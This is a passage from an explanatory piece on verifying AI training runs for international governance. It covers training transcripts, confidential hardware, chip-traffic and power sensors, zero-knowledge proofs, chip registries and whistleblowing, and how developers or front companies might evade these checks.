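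The prototype is secure only if the developer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult. That may be enough for their main purpose of letting researchers trust one another's results, but a company working for a foreign army would have more time and money to spend on breaking it.

Confidential hardware could strengthen such schemes without slowing the whole run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a provider fine-tunes a model on ordinary chips and gives the customer hashes of intermediate results. The customer then picks parts of the work, and confidential hardware repeats only those parts. A regulator could use the same procedure.

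### Several layers of evidence

Because each of these methods can fail, Baker and colleagues propose using several that fail for different reasons. They divide the task into four parts: confirming that declared runs took place as declared, that those runs comply with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Someone trying to cheat needs to defeat only one part and will choose the one with the weakest checks.

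Six layers of verification could each cover all four parts:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power draw and similar signals, combined with repeated segments of training
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

The middle layers exist because a verifier who distrusts whoever made or controls a chip has reason to doubt what the chip reports about itself. Separate devices can be simpler, and governments can add them to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can later repeat the work and compare the results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checks declared work with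 a sensor outside the GPU, but an operator who corrupts the reference recording can defeat the check without raising an alarm.

The layers can also interfere with one another. If the chips encrypt their traffic for confidential computing, verifiers can't read what a device on the cable records unless the operator shares the keys.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews are available now and work best in big organisations. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, each of whom was a potential whistleblower. The proposal is meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so an order for 1,000 GPUs for 30 days would fall below its scope.

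### From the program to its purpose

Even an unforgeable transcript would only partly show what the training was for. As Shavit writes, harmful and harmless training use the same hardware, so how much the transcript reveals depends on whether their code and data differ.

Military and civilian training runs sometimes differ plainly. A dataset of drone pictures with tanks and missile launchers labeled has few civilian uses, while records of millions of shopping baskets suggest a retailer. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the model's attempts can reveal more than any text, for instance if it rewards flight paths that avoid radar. A training transcript containing such material would be strong evidence of the model's intended use, and much harder to explain away than a pattern of power use.

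Biological data is more ambiguous. The drug company's protein sequences would show that its model is biological, but not whether it is meant for designing vaccines or toxins, because both tasks can use the same data. Rules about data and scale are therefore much easier to verify with a transcript than rules about purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule achieves the policy's aim.

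General text reveals least. Some of the front company's text comes from its military client, so an agreed program that searched the data for the names of weapons might find it. A careful company would expect this and use the rented chips only for text from the public internet. It could then fine-tune the model on the client's documents somewhere else. If the fine-tuning took 1 per cent of the 8.4 × 10²³ operations in the main run, a single server with eight H100s could finish in

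8.4 × 10²¹ ÷ (8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

The cloud provider's transcript would be complete and accurate but contain no trace of the client. Shavit acknowledges that his system does not cover training at this small scale, and that people can copy a finished model without detection.

Attestation could in principle also cover how the model is used after training. The training program could encrypt the finished weights so that only attested machines can run them, and those machines could log every query. The front company could then no longer hand over the model as a file. The logs would show which accounts used the model and what they asked, which is more direct evidence of end use than anything in a training transcript. But a stand-in could open the accounts, and honest customers who had paid to train a model would never receive a copy they could freely use.

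### Secrets, hidden chips and unwilling customers

A transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want, so a developer has good reason not to show it to outsiders. The tests by Choi and colleagues, however, require the verifier to see the data, the weights and the code. Shavit proposes that the developer hand over only hashes at first. The full transcript would later go into a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The inspector's tests would run there, and only the results would leave.

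A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a developer followed a procedure without revealing anything else about the work. Such proofs are usually too slow for training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model would need almost two hours per update, and training takes many thousands of updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the changes to the limited set of parameters that some fine-tuning methods adjust.

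These methods protect trade secrets fairly well when the rule being checked is precise. A program can count operations or look for biological sequences and report only one number. Judging purpose is harder to automate, because an investigator often does not know what to look for until something odd turns up. Letting a person browse the data would help but would bring back the risk of leaks.

Transcripts and certificates also cover only the chips that a verifier knows about. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so governments could count new chips there. Chips already sold are a bigger problem because many lack the necessary security features and their owners may be unknown. The directory would probably also miss the chips that smugglers have taken to China.

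Attestation reports and transcripts exist only if the customer or the owner of the chips agrees to produce them. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That is reasonable if the law or the rental contract requires a transcript and nearly everyone else provides one. Without such a requirement, a refusal shows only that the customer values its privacy.

The hardware could become more common because developers want to protect their models from theft, and the features that do this can also produce attestation reports. Shavit suggests using government purchasing programmes such as FedRAMP to encourage these features, which would give cloud companies a reason to install them before any rule on training exists. FedRAMP's assessors would then check that a provider's chips can produce a signed report. The provider would still have to require one from the front company,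 which could otherwise take its order to a competitor that didn't require a report.
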